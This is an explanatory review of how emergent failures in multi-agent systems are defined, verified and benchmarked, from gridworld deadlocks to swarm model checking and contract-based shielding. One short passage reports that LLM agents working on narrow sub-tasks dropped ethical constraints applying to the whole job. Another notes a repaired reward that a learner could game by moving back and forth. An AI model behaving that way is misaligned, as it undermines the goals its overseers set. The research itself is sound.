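# Benchmarks for Emergent Behaviour in Multi-Agent Systems: From Formal Specifications to Traffic, Factories and Cities

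## What emergence, specification and benchmark mean

A multi-agent system consists of several agents that each choose their own actions in a shared environment, such as cars on a motorway, robots in a warehouse or controllers on a power grid. Engineers often build and test the agents one at a time, but the system can fail even when every agent passes its own tests. Researchers call such a failure emergent because it comes from how the agents interact, not from a defect in any one of them. A benchmark for emergent behaviour would let engineers provoke and measure these failures before deploying the agents.

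### Two robots at one door

*Emergence in Multi-Agent Systems* (Altmann, Schönberger and colleagues, 2024) describes two simulated robots that start in separate rooms joined by a narrow door. Each has a target on the far side of the door and takes the shortest path to it. They start at the same distance from the door, so they reach it at the same moment and neither gets through. They stay there until the program ends the run.

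The rooms form a gridworld, a simulated environment of square cells in which agents move one cell per step. Each robot is an agent. At every step it receives an *observation*, the information it uses to choose an action, and then a *reward*, a number that measures how well it is doing. Here each step subtracts one point and reaching the target adds fifty. The agent's *policy* is the rule by which it turns observations into actions, and a good policy yields a high total reward over a run. The two robots' policies together make up the *joint policy*.

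In the version with learning agents, each robot's observation contains its own row and column, the row and column of its target, and nothing about the other robot. This is *partial observability*, which means that an agent acts on information about only part of the true state of the world. Altmann and colleagues also tried agents that plan a route over a complete map of the rooms. Those agents ended up in the same deadlock because each planned its route as if it were alone.

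The usual mathematical description of such a setting is a *Markov game*. It lists the agents, the possible states of the world, the actions open to each agent and what each agent observes in each state. It also gives each agent's reward and the probability that a combination of actions leads from one state to another. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and actions. From one agent's standpoint, the other agents are part of the environment, so a policy that works well for a robot in empty rooms can work badly once a second robot is added, even though the first robot hasn't changed.

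### One specification for the whole, one for each part

A specification is a statement about behaviour that is either true or false of a system. The *global specification*, written F*, states what the whole system is meant to do. In the doorway case, it requires both robots to reach their targets in as few steps as possible. The *local specification* of agent i, written F̂ᵢ, is what its designer builds or trains that agent to satisfy, through choices such as its reward and observations.

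Each robot goes straight to its target when it is alone in the two rooms, so it satisfies its local specification in the sense its builder could have checked. When both policies run together, they violate the global specification. From here on, *emergent failure* means a violation of the global specification even though every agent satisfies its local one.

Altmann and colleagues give two reasons why designers split a specification that already describes the goal well. First, agents interact in such complicated ways that a designer can simulate what a set of joint actions leads to, but can't work backwards from a joint goal to the right action for each agent. Second, the hardware often limits each agent to local information, so an agent may lack the facts it would need to follow F* directly. There is also a commercial reason to split the specification when an industrial site uses agents from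 different vendors, since each vendor can only promise what its own machine will do. The researchers compare their experiment to such a site because they trained their agents separately and then ran them together.

A system can fall short of its global specification for two reasons. The local specifications may not add up to the global one, as in the door example. The policy may also fail to meet its local specification, because training rarely produces an agent that acts correctly every time. Altmann and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote an earlier gap between what people want and the F* they write down, but they leave it to other fields and assume for their argument that F* is correct.

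### A vocabulary from car safety

Car engineers already have terms for these two losses. ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (ISO 21448, 2022) covers automated driving from simple driver assistance to full automation. It defines the safety of the intended functionality (SOTIF) as "the absence of unreasonable risk due ...". An older series, ISO 26262, deals with hazards from faults, such as a hardware failure. SOTIF deals with hazards that arise when the car has no such fault.

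ISO (2022) divides functional insufficiencies into two kinds. An *insufficiency of specification* is a gap in the requirements. For example, if nobody has fully specified a cruise control's following distance, the car may drive too close to the one in front. A *performance insufficiency* is a limit of the technology, such as a sensor with too short a range. Either kind does harm only when a *triggering condition* activates it. The standard's example is an emergency braking system on a motorway that mistakes a road sign for a vehicle ahead and brakes.

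Altmann and colleagues treat the mismatch between local and global specifications as an insufficiency of specification. In the doorway case, the equal distances would then be the triggering condition. Faster motors would not help, because both robots would still reach the door at the same time. Altmann and colleagues add that the same cause can also show up as a performance insufficiency, when a learned policy falls short of its local specification. An engineer who sees only the deadlock therefore can't always tell whether to fix the specification or the policy's performance.

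Altmann and colleagues, not the ISO standard, extend the idea from one car to a group of machines. ISO defines intended functionality "at the vehicle level". Its analysis starts from one "ego vehicle" and treats other road users as part of the surroundings. The nearest concept is the *multiple-point functional insufficiency*, a weakness in one element that leads to danger only in combination with weaknesses in other elements. This closely resembles what happens at the door, except that the elements all belong to a single vehicle. The definitions give a fleet no intended functionality of its own, so a hundred cars at a junction have no F* to violate. Later writers have taken up the extension. *From Logic Monopoly to Social Contract* (2026), on economies of autonomous agents, cites Altmann and colleagues for describing emergent effects in established safety terms.

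### Other senses of emergence

In some fields, the word "emergence" covers far more than failures. The physicist Philip Anderson popularised it with his 1972 essay "More is different". According to *Fifty years of 'More is different'*, his point was that "at each level of complexity entirely new properties appear". Chemistry, for instance, obeys the laws of physics, yet nobody can infer chemistry from physics. In *Is Complexity Physics?*, Anderson (1991) traced the term to nineteenth-century debates about evolution, where it meant properties that do not already exist in the underlying material. Life and consciousness were the classic examples.

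In *Types and Forms of Emergence*, Fromm similarly calls a property of a system emergent if none of the system's fundamental elements has it. He then sorts cases by feedback, meaning whether and how the whole acts back on its parts.

| Type | Feedback | Predictability | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| I. Nominal | None from the whole to the parts | Predictable | The function of a computer program; the pressure of a gas |
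| II. Weak | From the whole to the parts, either damping or amplifying | Predictable in principle | Foraging in an ant colony (damping); a stock-market bubble (amplifying) |
| III. Multiple | Many loops, with damping and amplification together, or with learning | Chaotic or unpredictable | Zebra stripes; jumps in the complexity of an ecosystem |
| IV. Strong | All of these, and between different systems too | Unpredictable even in principle | Life; culture |

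The pressure of a gas is type I emergence because, although no single molecule has a pressure, the pressure gives no molecule a new role. Ants lay scent trails and follow those the colony has laid, which keeps their foraging orderly. In a market bubble, people buy because others are buying, and each purchase gives others more reason to buy. Zebra stripes need both effects at once, with pigment production reinforcing itself at short range and suppressing itself further away.

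Fromm argues for type IV emergence by counting possible proteins. Twenty amino acids in chains of 60 to 100 allow close to 10^120 different proteins, and 10^120 is his rough figure for all the bits that the matter in the universe has ever processed. This shows that no possible computer could list all the cases, which is arguably a weaker claim than unpredictability in principle.

Altmann and colleagues place multi-agent systems mostly in types II and III and concentrate on type III, because it involves several kinds of feedback and is hard to predict. Their own doorway example doesn't fit type III well, because anyone who draws the two shortest paths on squared paper can predict the deadlock.

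According to *Classifying Emergence in Robot Swarms* (2025), researchers use "weak" and "strong" in different ways, and some definitions depend on whether the observer is surprised. Under those definitions, a system could change type as people come to understand it better. Comparing behaviour with a specification avoids this problem, because the result is the same whether or not anyone expected the robots to get stuck. It also separates useful emergence from harmful emergence. An ant trail is emergent in Fromm's sense, but it would count as an emergent failure only if it broke a specification for the colony. However, this approach depends entirely on F*, which somebody has to write.

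### Emergent abilities in language models

In work on large language models, the systems behind chatbots, "emergence" usually has a different meaning. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Chi and colleagues, 2022) calls an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it. *Large Language Models and Emergence* (Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell, 2025) gives the example of three-digit addition. A model with six billion parameters got 1% of the answers right, one with 13 billion got 8%, and one with 175 billion got 80%.

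Researchers disagree about how sudden such jumps are. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) summarises the best-known objection, made by Schaeffer and colleagues in 2023, that an all-or-nothing score such as "exact match" can show a leap where a smoother measure shows steady progress. Other researchers doubt that this explains every case, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) still records disagreement about how unpredictable the jumps are. Krakauer and colleagues object to how the word "emergence" is used. They argue that in complexity science, emergence requires a new and shorter description of the whole that still predicts its behaviour, as fluid dynamics predicts the flow of water without tracking molecules. Emergence in this sense does not require a sudden change.

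The doorway deadlock is different because the robots' size and skills stay the same, and the failure appears when there are two of them. Teams of language-model agents can fail this way too. Shen, Zhu and colleagues (2026) found in *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents* that agents working on narrow sub-tasks dropped ethical constraints that applied to the whole job. *Aligning AI Teams* (2026) reports a similar gap, though only for Anthropic's Claude models.

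### Benchmarks and fidelity

A *benchmark* is a fixed set of tasks, measures and comparison rules that researchers can use to score different systems. A simulated environment is only one part of it. Altmann and colleagues published the code for the doorway and for a second gridworld, in which one robot can trail another without collecting anything, but they present both as toy examples. To turn the doorway into a benchmark, someone would have to fix the room layouts, the number of robots and what each robot may observe, and then decide what counts as a good result.

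That last decision is harder than it looks. Suppose one robot always pushes through the door first. Its own score improves, but the other robot waits longer. This is an *externality*, a harm that one agent's behaviour imposes on others, and a benchmark that scored only the first robot would miss it. A second problem, familiar from the dispute over language models, is that a yes-or-no measure, such as whether both robots got through, can make a gradual decline look like a sudden collapse. Counting the steps as well would show the delays building up.

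A score also needs to be compared with a *matched baseline*, a second run of the same scenario in which only the controller under test is replaced. Without one, it is unclear whether the controller caused a deadlock or the building had too few doors.

Whether these scores are informative about a real warehouse depends on the simulation's *fidelity*, meaning how closely it reproduces the features of the real system that matter to the question asked. In the doorway case, more realistic timing might change the result completely, while realistic graphics would add nothing. Two robots on a grid can arrive at the same step, but real robots differ slightly in speed, so one might get through first. Real robots also have width and need room to brake, so they could block each other where the grid shows free cells.

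According to ISO, only a simulation can contain the complete scene, while a real vehicle perceives an "incomplete, inaccurate, uncertain and potentially erroneous projection" of it. This makes a global specification far easier to check in simulation than in a road test.

### The request for better benchmarks

Altmann and colleagues call their environments "relatively simple" and accept that these may not capture the full complexity of real applications. Their formal argument assumes that designers know the global specification accurately, which they doubt will always be true. They call for more sophisticated benchmarks that connect the formal account to practical settings, and expect their work to matter for autonomous transport, smart cities, collaborative robotics and intelligent manufacturing.

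The request does not specify how many agents such a benchmark should contain, or who should write F* when the robots at the door belong to different companies. It also sets no standard for how closely a simulation must match a real street or factory floor before a deadlock in the simulation counts as evidence about the real setting.

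## Formal models of emergence and what they prove

Altmann and colleagues want benchmarks that connect their formal account of emergence to real applications. Their account consists of definitions and an informal argument, but no theorem. Other researchers have proved theorems about emergence, but for narrower classes of agents and on very small examples.

### The first definition

The account starts from the joint policy, which Altmann and colleagues write as

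π = π₁ ⊗ π₂ ⊗ … ⊗ π_N

Here πᵢ is the policy of agent i, N is the number of agents, and ⊗ is an operator that combines components into a system. Usually ⊗ collects the agents' actions into a list. When each agent has only local information, ⊗ must also split the world state into the observations that each policy receives.

The next element is a specification F, a Boolean predicate, meaning a function that is either true or false. F(π) is true only if every behaviour of the system satisfies the specification, so one bad run in a million makes it false. The specification needn't fix each action. For example, "no two robots collide" leaves the robots free to do almost anything else.

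A property of the system is then emergent if

F(π) ≠ F(π₁) ∧ … ∧ F(π_N)

The symbol ∧ means "and". The right-hand side is true if each agent satisfies F on its own, and the left-hand side is the result for all the agents together. With two agents there are eight possible cases:

| F(π₁) | F(π₂) | F(π₁) ∧ F(π₂) | F(π) | Emergent? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| true | true | true | true | no |
| true | true | true | false | yes |
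| true | false | false | true | yes |
| true | false | false | false | no |
| false | true | false | true | yes |
| false | true | false | false | no |
| false | false | false | true | yes |
| false | false | false | false | no |

The doorway deadlock belongs in the second row, because each robot succeeds alone and the pair fails. In the other three emergent cases, the pair succeeds although at least one robot fails alone, as when two robots together lift a crate too heavy for either. So most cases that satisfy this definition are beneficial surprises. That fits the older, neutral sense of emergence, but a safety engineer is looking only for the case in the second row.

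The definition can also miss a harmful interaction. Suppose one of the doorway robots has a broken wheel and can't reach its target even in empty rooms. The right-hand side and F(π) are now both false, so nothing counts as emergent under the definition, even though the robots will jam at the door once someone repairs the wheel.

"Both robots reach their targets" also has no clear truth value for a single robot. To apply the formula, someone has to restate F to make sense for any number of agents, for example as "every robot present reaches its target".

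### The second definition

Altmann and colleagues also define emergence using local specifications, which they join into a single system specification, F̂ = F̂₁ ∧ … ∧ F̂_N. They call behaviour emergent when it fulfils F̂ but violates F*. This definition excludes the beneficial surprises, and it is what "emergent failure" has meant here so far.

In their notation, F̂ᵢ is a condition on agent i's policy alone, and the doorway example depends on this. If an engineer checked "reach your target" while both robots were running, both would fail, and the deadlock would be an ordinary violation of the local specifications.

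A system with only one agent shows how the two definitions differ. If N = 1, the joint policy is π₁, and the first definition requires F(π₁) ≠ F(π₁), which is impossible. The second definition can still hold. For example, a cleaning robot's reward may depend only on the area it cleans, although its owner also wants it to keep away from the stairs. If the robot cleans the whole area but falls down the stairs, it satisfies F̂₁ and violates F*. This failure is emergent under the second definition even though there is no other agent, so that definition doesn't separate a badly written specification from a failure of interaction.

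A footnote in the paper allows the environment to count as another agent, which is a possible way around this problem. The robot and the staircase would then be a two-agent system. But the first definition would need a truth value for the robot without any surroundings, and every mistake about the surroundings would become an interaction between agents, removing the distinction between the two.

Combining the two definitions works better. An engineer could count a failure as emergent only if every agent meets its local specification, every agent also meets the global one when it runs alone, and the group still fails. The doorway robots pass this test, but the cleaning robot doesn't, because it breaks F* by itself. The test can't be applied to jobs that no agent can do alone, such as lifting the heavy crate.

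### Two approximations and a yes-or-no answer

The argument for why emergence happens rests on the two approximations described earlier, in which local specifications approximate F* and policies approximate the local specifications. Altmann and colleagues trace emergence to the first approximation. They connect the specifications with the formula F* ⊢ F̂, where ⊢ usually means that the right-hand side follows from the left. If F̂ did follow from F*, the local specifications would be correct but incomplete, and a designer could repair them by adding requirements.

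The doorway case doesn't fit this reading. In a good joint solution, one robot waits or takes a detour, but each local specification requires the shortest path, which rules that solution out. The designer therefore has to relax one of the local specifications as well as add to it.

The second approximation causes a problem for the definition itself. For a learned policy, the paper uses F̂ᵢ ≈ true to mean that the agent fulfils its specification "most of the time" or "under certain conditions", but a Boolean predicate can only be true or false. If F̂ᵢ is true only when every behaviour conforms, an agent that conforms 99.9% of the time doesn't satisfy it. Under this strict reading, a group of such agents could never show emergence in the second sense.

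One solution is to judge each run separately, by whether the group failed even though the agents kept to their local specifications. This requires local specifications that an engineer can check when other agents are present, such as "take the move that looks best given your observation" rather than "reach your target".

The global specification is also either true or false, so a pair that takes one step too many gets the same "false" as a pair that never arrives. Altmann and colleagues count steps instead in their gridworld runs. Because they assume that F* is known and correct, their account cannot reveal a mistake in it.

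### Writing down what a swarm should do

Researchers in swarm robotics, which uses large groups of simple and usually identical robots, had worked on the same gap long before. *On Formal Specification of Emergent Behaviours in Swarm Robotic Systems* (Winfield, Sa and colleagues, 2005) proposed four steps: specify each robot, combine these specifications into one for the swarm, specify the desired collective behaviour, and then try to prove that the swarm's specification implies that behaviour. In Altmann's notation, the aim is to prove that F̂ implies F*.

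They wrote the specifications in *temporal logic*, which extends ordinary logic with operators such as "at the next moment", "at some later moment" and "at every later moment". Their example was a swarm of robots that use radio to stay together. Each robot drives forward and regularly broadcasts a message that only nearby robots can receive. If it receives messages from too few neighbours, it turns round. When it has found the swarm again, it turns in a random direction so that the robots don't bunch together.

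For the logical version, Winfield and colleagues simplified this a good deal. The robots move on a grid, face one of four directions and turn back only when they have lost every neighbour. They have no collision avoidance. One robot moves at a time, in any order. Two collective properties were the targets:

- Again and again, without end, there is a moment when every robot has at least one neighbour in range.
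- From some moment on, every robot always has at least k neighbours in range.

The second property does not guarantee that a swarm stays together, although it sounds as if it does. Winfield and colleagues point out that a swarm could split into separate groups of k + 1 robots and still satisfy it, and that their algorithm can produce such splits. This is a concrete case of the problem that Altmann and colleagues set aside. An engineer who used the second property as F* could correctly prove that it holds, and the swarm could still split.

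The 2005 paper contributes a language and a method, but it doesn't report a proof of either property. It rewrites the specification for a finite grid and a finite number of robots so that an automatic theorem prover called TeMP can process it. It reports that TeMP could carry out proofs of this kind, though slowly.

### How many robots are enough?

A proof that a swarm of ten robots behaves correctly may not hold for eleven. *Verifying Emergent Properties of Swarms* (Kouvaros and Lomuscio, 2015) gives the example of a rule that keeps ten flying robots in formation but fails when another joins. Real swarms change size as robots fail or operators add more, so a guarantee for one size is of limited use. Checking every size in turn would never end, and the general problem of verifying a system for any number of components is undecidable, meaning no algorithm can solve it in all cases.

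Kouvaros and Lomuscio therefore asked whether there is a number t such that the property holds in every swarm of t or more robots. If such a number exists, they call the property emergent and t an *emergence threshold*. Their definition differs from both of Altmann's in that it makes no comparison with single agents or local specifications, and the property is usually a desired one, although the formula could also express a failure.

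The procedure for finding t has three steps. The first builds an abstract model that follows a few robots individually and records only which states the rest occupy, not how many robots are in each. The second lists the possible histories of this model and cuts off loops once further repetition makes no difference to the property. The third counts how many robots are needed to act out every remaining history. A *model checker*, a program that searches all the states a system can reach, then tests the property on a swarm of that size. Whether the property holds or fails there, the result is the same for every larger swarm.

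This works because the robots perceive so little. They all follow the same program and act at the same time on a finite grid, and each receives only the set of actions its neighbours perform, so it can't tell one braking neighbour from ten. Once there are enough robots for every combination of actions to occur, adding more changes nothing that a robot could notice. A property in this class therefore can't keep changing as the swarm grows, for example by holding for even numbers of robots and failing for odd ones. This limited perception is a strong restriction for modelling congestion, where it matters a great deal whether one car is ahead or ten.

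Kouvaros and Lomuscio applied the procedure to a simplified version of the Beta algorithm, another method for gathering robots. A robot that loses contact with a neighbour checks how many of its other neighbours can still detect the lost one. If the number is below a limit β, the robot turns round. Otherwise it makes a random right-angle turn if it has gained neighbours and drives straight on if it hasn't. The arena was a 5×5 grid that wrapped round at the edges. The property was that every robot knows it will eventually be permanently connected to all the others.

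The threshold was 16. The property is false with 16 robots, so it is also false for every larger number. Because the property requires success in every possible run, its failure means that at least one run goes wrong, and the robots may still gather in many others. This is somewhat weaker than Kouvaros and Lomuscio's conclusion that the robots won't gather into a stable cluster. The example also sets β to zero, which disables the turn-back as the paper words the rule, since a count can't be less than zero. The example illustrates the method well but is poor evidence about the Beta algorithm.

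### Adding chance

Many swarm algorithms rely on random choices. Lomuscio and Pirovano, in *Verifying Emergence of Bounded Time Properties in Probabilistic Swarm Systems* (2018), extended the method to identical agents that choose actions with fixed probabilities, in an environment that has no randomness of its own. The extended method checks properties of the form "with probability at least p, this happens within k steps".

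Their argument starts from the observation that, in a very large swarm, some agent will almost certainly take each action possible at a given step. They build an abstract model in which every possible action does occur at every step, and calculate the probability y that the property holds in that model. The property is emergent if y is greater than p and not emergent if y is smaller. If the two are equal, checking one small swarm determines whether the property is emergent.

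The threshold is the smallest swarm size at which every possible path has at least one agent on it with sufficient probability. Finding it is a version of the coupon collector's problem, where the goal is to find how many random coupons a person must draw to own at least one of each kind.

They tested the method on an algorithm for covering an area, which could serve for cleaning or surveillance. Simulated ants walk on a grid that wraps round at the edges, and each cell stores a count of visits. An ant adds one to the count of its cell, looks at the four neighbouring cells and moves to the one with the lowest count, choosing at random if there is a tie. All the ants start in the same corner. These are the numbers of ants from which the method guarantees that they visit every cell in time:

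| Required probability | 3×3 grid, 7 steps | 5×5 grid, 13 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 16 | 70 |
| 0.50 | 20 | 85 |
| 0.75 | 26 | 105 |
| 0.95 | 38 | 145 |
| 0.99 | 51 | 183 |

The time limits are as tight as they can be. On the small grid, the furthest cell is two moves away, each move takes three steps, and the ant needs one more step to mark the cell, which makes seven. Enough ants can therefore cover the whole grid in the time a single ant would need to reach and mark the furthest cell. The thresholds may be much higher than necessary, because a swarm can succeed without having an ant on every possible path.

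The method reaches its limits quickly. On a 10×10 grid, the program took about four seconds to establish that a 31-step version of the property is emergent, but it ran out of time before finding a threshold.

### Adding neural networks

None of these agents had learned components. In *Formal Verification of Parameterised Neural-symbolic Multi-agent Systems* (2024), Kouvaros, Botoeva and De Bonis-Campbell give each agent a neural network for perception, while ordinary program code still determines which actions are available. As before, the agents are identical and can observe which actions occurred but not how many agents performed them. The verified properties cover a fixed number of steps.

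The example is a game about guarding a colony. Every agent starts with three health points and can have at most four. In each round, an agent loses two points if it guards and regains one if it rests. If nobody guards, everyone loses three points. An agent with no points left is dead. Kouvaros and colleagues used four-player games to train a tiny network that takes an agent's health as input and determines whether the agent volunteers for guard duty.

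They first asked whether any run could leave two agents alive after a given number of rounds. A colony of two is enough for two rounds, but three, four or five rounds require at least three members. This is because a colony of two, with one agent guarding and one resting, loses a point each round. With three agents, the two that rest gain exactly as much as the one that guards loses, so they can take turns.

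The second question was whether the agents survive in every possible run. Survival isn't guaranteed for even one round, whatever the size of the colony. Agents that volunteer remain free to rest, so in one possible run they all rest at once, and each loses all three points and dies. This is close to an emergent failure in Altmann's sense, because the colony dies out even though every agent follows its program. However, Kouvaros and colleagues don't check the agents against separate local specifications.

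Brute force is slow here too. Checking six agents directly for four rounds took more than an hour on a network with two layers of four artificial neurons each.

### Looking for emergence without a specification

All of these methods need somebody to write down the collective property first. Szabo and Teo (2015), in *Formalization of Weak Emergence in Multiagent Systems*, tried to do without it. They describe each agent by a formal grammar, a set of rules for producing strings of symbols, and let all the agents write on a shared tape. The words on the tape stand for states of the system. They then calculate

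L_ξ = L_whole − L_sum

L_whole contains every state that can arise when the agents interact with each other and with their environment. L_sum contains the states that result from superimposing the agents' separate behaviours, without interaction. The candidates for emergence are the states in L_whole that are not in L_sum, written L_whole − L_sum.

The idea comes from Kubik, who demonstrated it in 2003 on a small example from the Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off depending on their neighbours. Kubik's agents couldn't move, and the sets of states became too large to compute. Szabo and Teo allow moving agents, agents of different types and agents that join or leave. They also measure how strongly agents interact, which lets them discard many states. They tested the approach on a standard simulation of flocking birds and say this shows that it is feasible but needs improvement.

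In the doorway example, each robot, when alone, passes through the cell just in front of the door, so superimposing their paths produces the state in which both robots stand at the door, facing each other. If the words on the tape record only positions, this state is in both sets, and the subtraction removes it. The new behaviour in the deadlock is that the robots stay there, which a single snapshot doesn't show. Szabo and Teo recognise that emergence has a time dimension, and they treat their set as a starting point from which someone still has to identify emergent properties.

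Other methods track a single measurement. Szabo and Teo review one that compares a system's entropy, or disorder, at the start and end of a run and treats a fall as a sign of emergence. This gives a number instead of a yes or no, but someone has to know in advance which quantity to measure.

These technical choices reflect a dispute about whether emergence is a property of the system or depends on the observer. On the view Szabo and Teo call philosophical, whether a property is emergent depends on the observer's knowledge, tools and scale of observation. On the view they call scientific, emergence belongs to the system regardless of who is watching. Their subtraction is meant to support the scientific view, but it still depends partly on an observer, because someone has to choose what a word on the tape records. The doorway example shows that this choice can determine whether a behaviour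 counts as emergent.

Comparing behaviour with F* gives the same answer whoever does it, but people with different interests may write F* differently. If one company's robots always go through the door first and another's always wait, the warehouse owner may see nothing wrong, while the second company, which is contracted to deliver quickly, sees a failure. Detecting emergence without a specification doesn't avoid this problem, because Szabo and Teo also want to know whether an emergent property is harmful, and judging harm requires a standard.

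### When it is enough for each agent to comply

If the local specifications together imply the global one, an emergent failure is impossible. One way to construct such local specifications is *assume-guarantee reasoning*, in which each component guarantees something on the assumption that the others keep their guarantees.

*Contract-Based Compositional Shielding for Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Adalat, Hamel-De le Court and Belardinelli, 2026) applies this to agents that learn as a team. It uses *shields*, filters that remove unsafe actions before an agent chooses. A central shield could monitor all the agents and block only dangerous combinations of actions, but the agents are meant to run without central control. Each agent therefore needs its own list of permitted actions, and every combination of permitted actions across the agents has to be safe.

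Their smallest example has two agents that each choose 0 or 1. Only the combination (1, 1) is unsafe, and (1, 0) gives the team its highest reward. If neither agent knows anything about the other, both must choose 0 to be safe, and the team loses its best option. If agent 2 promises always to choose 0, agent 1 can safely choose 1.

A *contract* is a list of such promises, one for each agent. The reasoning looks circular, because agent 1 relies on agent 2's promise and agent 2 may rely on agent 1's. Earlier work avoided the circle by putting the agents in a fixed order and letting each one rely only on those before it. Adalat and colleagues instead certify the whole contract at once, on two conditions:

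1. The promises together imply the global specification.
2. From the starting state, the agents are able to keep all the promises for ever.

To test the second condition, a program starts with every possible state of the system, including the status of each promise. It deletes the states in which a promise is already broken. It then repeatedly deletes any state in which no choice of permissions guarantees that the agents stay within the remaining states, until no such state is left. If the starting state remains, the contract meets the condition.

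The guarantee then follows by induction. The system starts in a surviving state, and every permitted combination of actions leads to another surviving state, so no promise is broken and the global specification holds. This applies to every possible run, including those during training. Unlike the doorway robots, the agents have to keep their promises while operating together, so passing a test in isolation does not count.

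The theorem assumes that the finite model includes everything that can happen after each action. It also assumes that each agent stays within its permissions and can work them out from its own observations. Agents may switch to a different contract only between runs, and the global specification must be a safety property, meaning one that forbids something from ever happening.

That last assumption matters for the doorway because a rule against collisions is a safety property, and two robots that stand at the door forever satisfy it. "Both robots eventually arrive" isn't a safety property, although it becomes one with a deadline, such as "within 30 steps". The deadlock would break if the second robot were required to wait until the first had passed through the door. But to follow that rule, the second robot would need the first one's position, and Altmann's learning robots don't observe each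 other.

Adalat and colleagues tested the method in six simulated environments, with 15 variants of learning algorithms. In one environment, called Pressure Plate, two agents hold doors open by standing on plates while a third runs to a goal. The safety rule is that the runner must always have a way back until it reaches the goal. Without promises, the runner can't rely on the doors staying open, so its shield stops it from going through. If the two holders agree to a contract promising to stay on their plates, the runner can go through.

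In three of the six environments, no set of independent shields could enforce the global rule. These included Pressure Plate and a small warehouse in which an empty robot must not keep blocking a robot that carries a requested shelf. Where independent shields did work, contracts led to higher rewards, approaching those of a centrally controlled team. In the largest cases, the program searched up to 12,001 candidate contracts and certified up to 390.

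The experiments measure reward and show that safe teams can still do their job well. Safety is established by the theorem, and the experiments don't test whether the finite model matches its environment. The agents also may not find the best safe behaviour, because the list of certified contracts may not include one that allows it. The method assumes a common reward and a single designer who certifies everyone's promises, and two vendors who share a warehouse may have neither.

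### Proofs about models and robots with bodies

One objection to all these proofs is that they leave out physics. In the ant example, a 3×3 grid has nine cells and the lowest threshold is 16 ants, so ants must be able to share a cell. The Beta example must also allow sharing, because its result covers swarms of any size in an arena of 25 cells. In a model like that, no robot can block a door, so the proofs can be correct and still exclude the kind of failure that started this discussion.

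Winfield and colleagues anticipated part of the objection. They argue that collision avoidance isn't essential to the behaviour they wanted to specify, and that an engineer can make the cells and time steps small enough to describe smooth movement. That is right in principle, but they chose a coarse grid to keep the number of logical clauses manageable, and Lomuscio and Pirovano's program already failed to find a threshold for a grid of 100 cells.

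A proof covers every run of the model, not only the runs that someone has simulated. In the guarding game, the colony dies if every volunteer rests in the same round. If that is rare, thousands of simulated games might not include it, but the model checker is certain to find it. The proof about the Beta algorithm covers infinitely many swarm sizes, which no number of simulations could do.

Kouvaros and colleagues prove, for their class of systems, that if one model can do everything another can, then whatever is true of every run of the first is true of every run of the second. An engineer can use the same principle to account for some of the physics a model leaves out, by making the model deliberately loose. For instance, a command to move forward might take the robot one cell, two cells or none. If the robots never collide in any run of the loose model, they won't collide in reality either,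 as long as their real movements stay within those limits, which only measurements on real robots can establish.

However, the looser the model, the harder it is to prove anything about it, because it also contains runs that no real robot would produce. The principle also works only for statements about every run. If two guards can survive in some run of a loose model, two real guards still might not be able to.

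## Gridworld experiments and what they leave out

The proofs described above start from a finished model and a property to check. Altmann and colleagues instead built two small gridworlds, put two agents in each and compared what the agents did with what the researchers had wanted. One gridworld is the doorway, and in the other the agents collect coins.

### Collecting coins

The coins lie along a quarter circle, and the two agents have to collect all of them in as few steps as possible. An agent can move up, down, left or right. The reward is the same as in the doorway task, and Altmann and colleagues write it as the weights (−1, 50).

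The experiments used two kinds of agent. The *planners* treat the task as a travelling-salesperson problem, which means finding the lowest-cost tour of a set of places. A planner calculates the cost of each move and builds its tour greedily. The *learners* use advantage actor-critic, a reinforcement-learning method in which one neural network chooses actions and another estimates the reward still to come. Actions that turn out better than the estimate become more likely. A learner's observation has the same form as in the doorway task, with the nearest coin as the target.

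In the main example there are five coins, and the agent on the left is equally far from one at the top left and one at the bottom right. If it heads for the bottom right, the other agent, which is four steps closer, gets there first. The same happens at the next coin, and the left agent ends up trailing the other along a zigzag route without collecting anything. The run takes 20 steps, the length of the leading agent's route, so it would have taken just as long with the trailing agent switched off.

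To see how often this happens, the researchers scattered between 2 and 12 coins at random along the same quarter circle. Both kinds of agent showed the effect in 15 of 20 layouts. That share is weak evidence of how common the effect is in real warehouses, because the researchers had designed the grid to produce it.

The planners' repair changes what a step costs. The new weights are

P = (−0.55 − 0.05y, 50)

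where y is the agent's row. A step costs 0.60 points where y = 1, 0.65 where y = 2, and so on. This breaks the tie between the two coins and sends the left agent upwards.

The learners' repair changes how an agent measures the distance to a coin. If another agent stands on the way, the distance to that agent counts as an extra cost:

distance to coin = path to coin + path to the other agent, if the other agent is on the path

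distance to coin = path to coin, otherwise

In the example, this adds four steps to the distance to the bottom-right coin, so the left agent chooses the top one. With either repair, the left agent collects two coins and the other collects three. Altmann and colleagues ran the 20 layouts with and without the repairs as a matched baseline, and the repairs saved at least four steps on average. They also note that the new distance measure can miss cases where two agents' paths to the same coin cross only just before they reach it, because the added distance comes too late to change the choice.

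### Repairing the doorway

The deadlock at the door, which the program cuts off after 30 steps, was harder to fix than the trailing. For the planners, Altmann and colleagues bent the step costs in both directions at once:

P = ((5/y) · ∛(x/4 − 1) − 1, 50)

Here x is the agent's column. The optimal route now leads one agent around the centre of its room, which gives the other time to come through the door. The pair needs 16.8 steps on average, with a 95% confidence interval of about 16.1 to 17.5.

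As written, this formula rewards some steps. At x = 5 and y = 1, a move adds about two points instead of subtracting one. The researchers used the formula only for the planners, but a learning agent with the same reward might raise its score by moving back and forth on such cells, in which case the fix would have created a new mismatch between the reward and the goal.

The learners get an *auxiliary target*, an extra cell that one agent must visit before its own target if both agents are equally far from their targets. In the experiment, the left agent takes a two-step detour and the other agent gets through first. The pair finishes in 13 steps on average.

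That average covers only the six training runs that converged, out of ten that Altmann and colleagues started with different random seeds (the numbers that fix a program's random choices). In the coin task, they also left out one run of ten because it didn't converge. Leaving out these runs is reasonable when testing whether emergent failures occur, because an agent that hasn't learned its own task doesn't satisfy its local specification. It is less reasonable when measuring how well the repair works, because an engineer who used the same training method would have ended up without a working agent four times out of ten.

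The researchers also knew which failure they were repairing. The auxiliary target applies when the distances are equal, which is the condition that causes the deadlock. In the code Altmann and colleagues published, the learners' repairs are two separate functions, one for each gridworld. The results therefore show that a designer who understands a failure can remove it by changing costs or observations, but not that the method would find a failure nobody had noticed. The paper suggests looking for such failures with anomaly detection, which would flag situations that an agent never met in training, such as the presence of a second robot.

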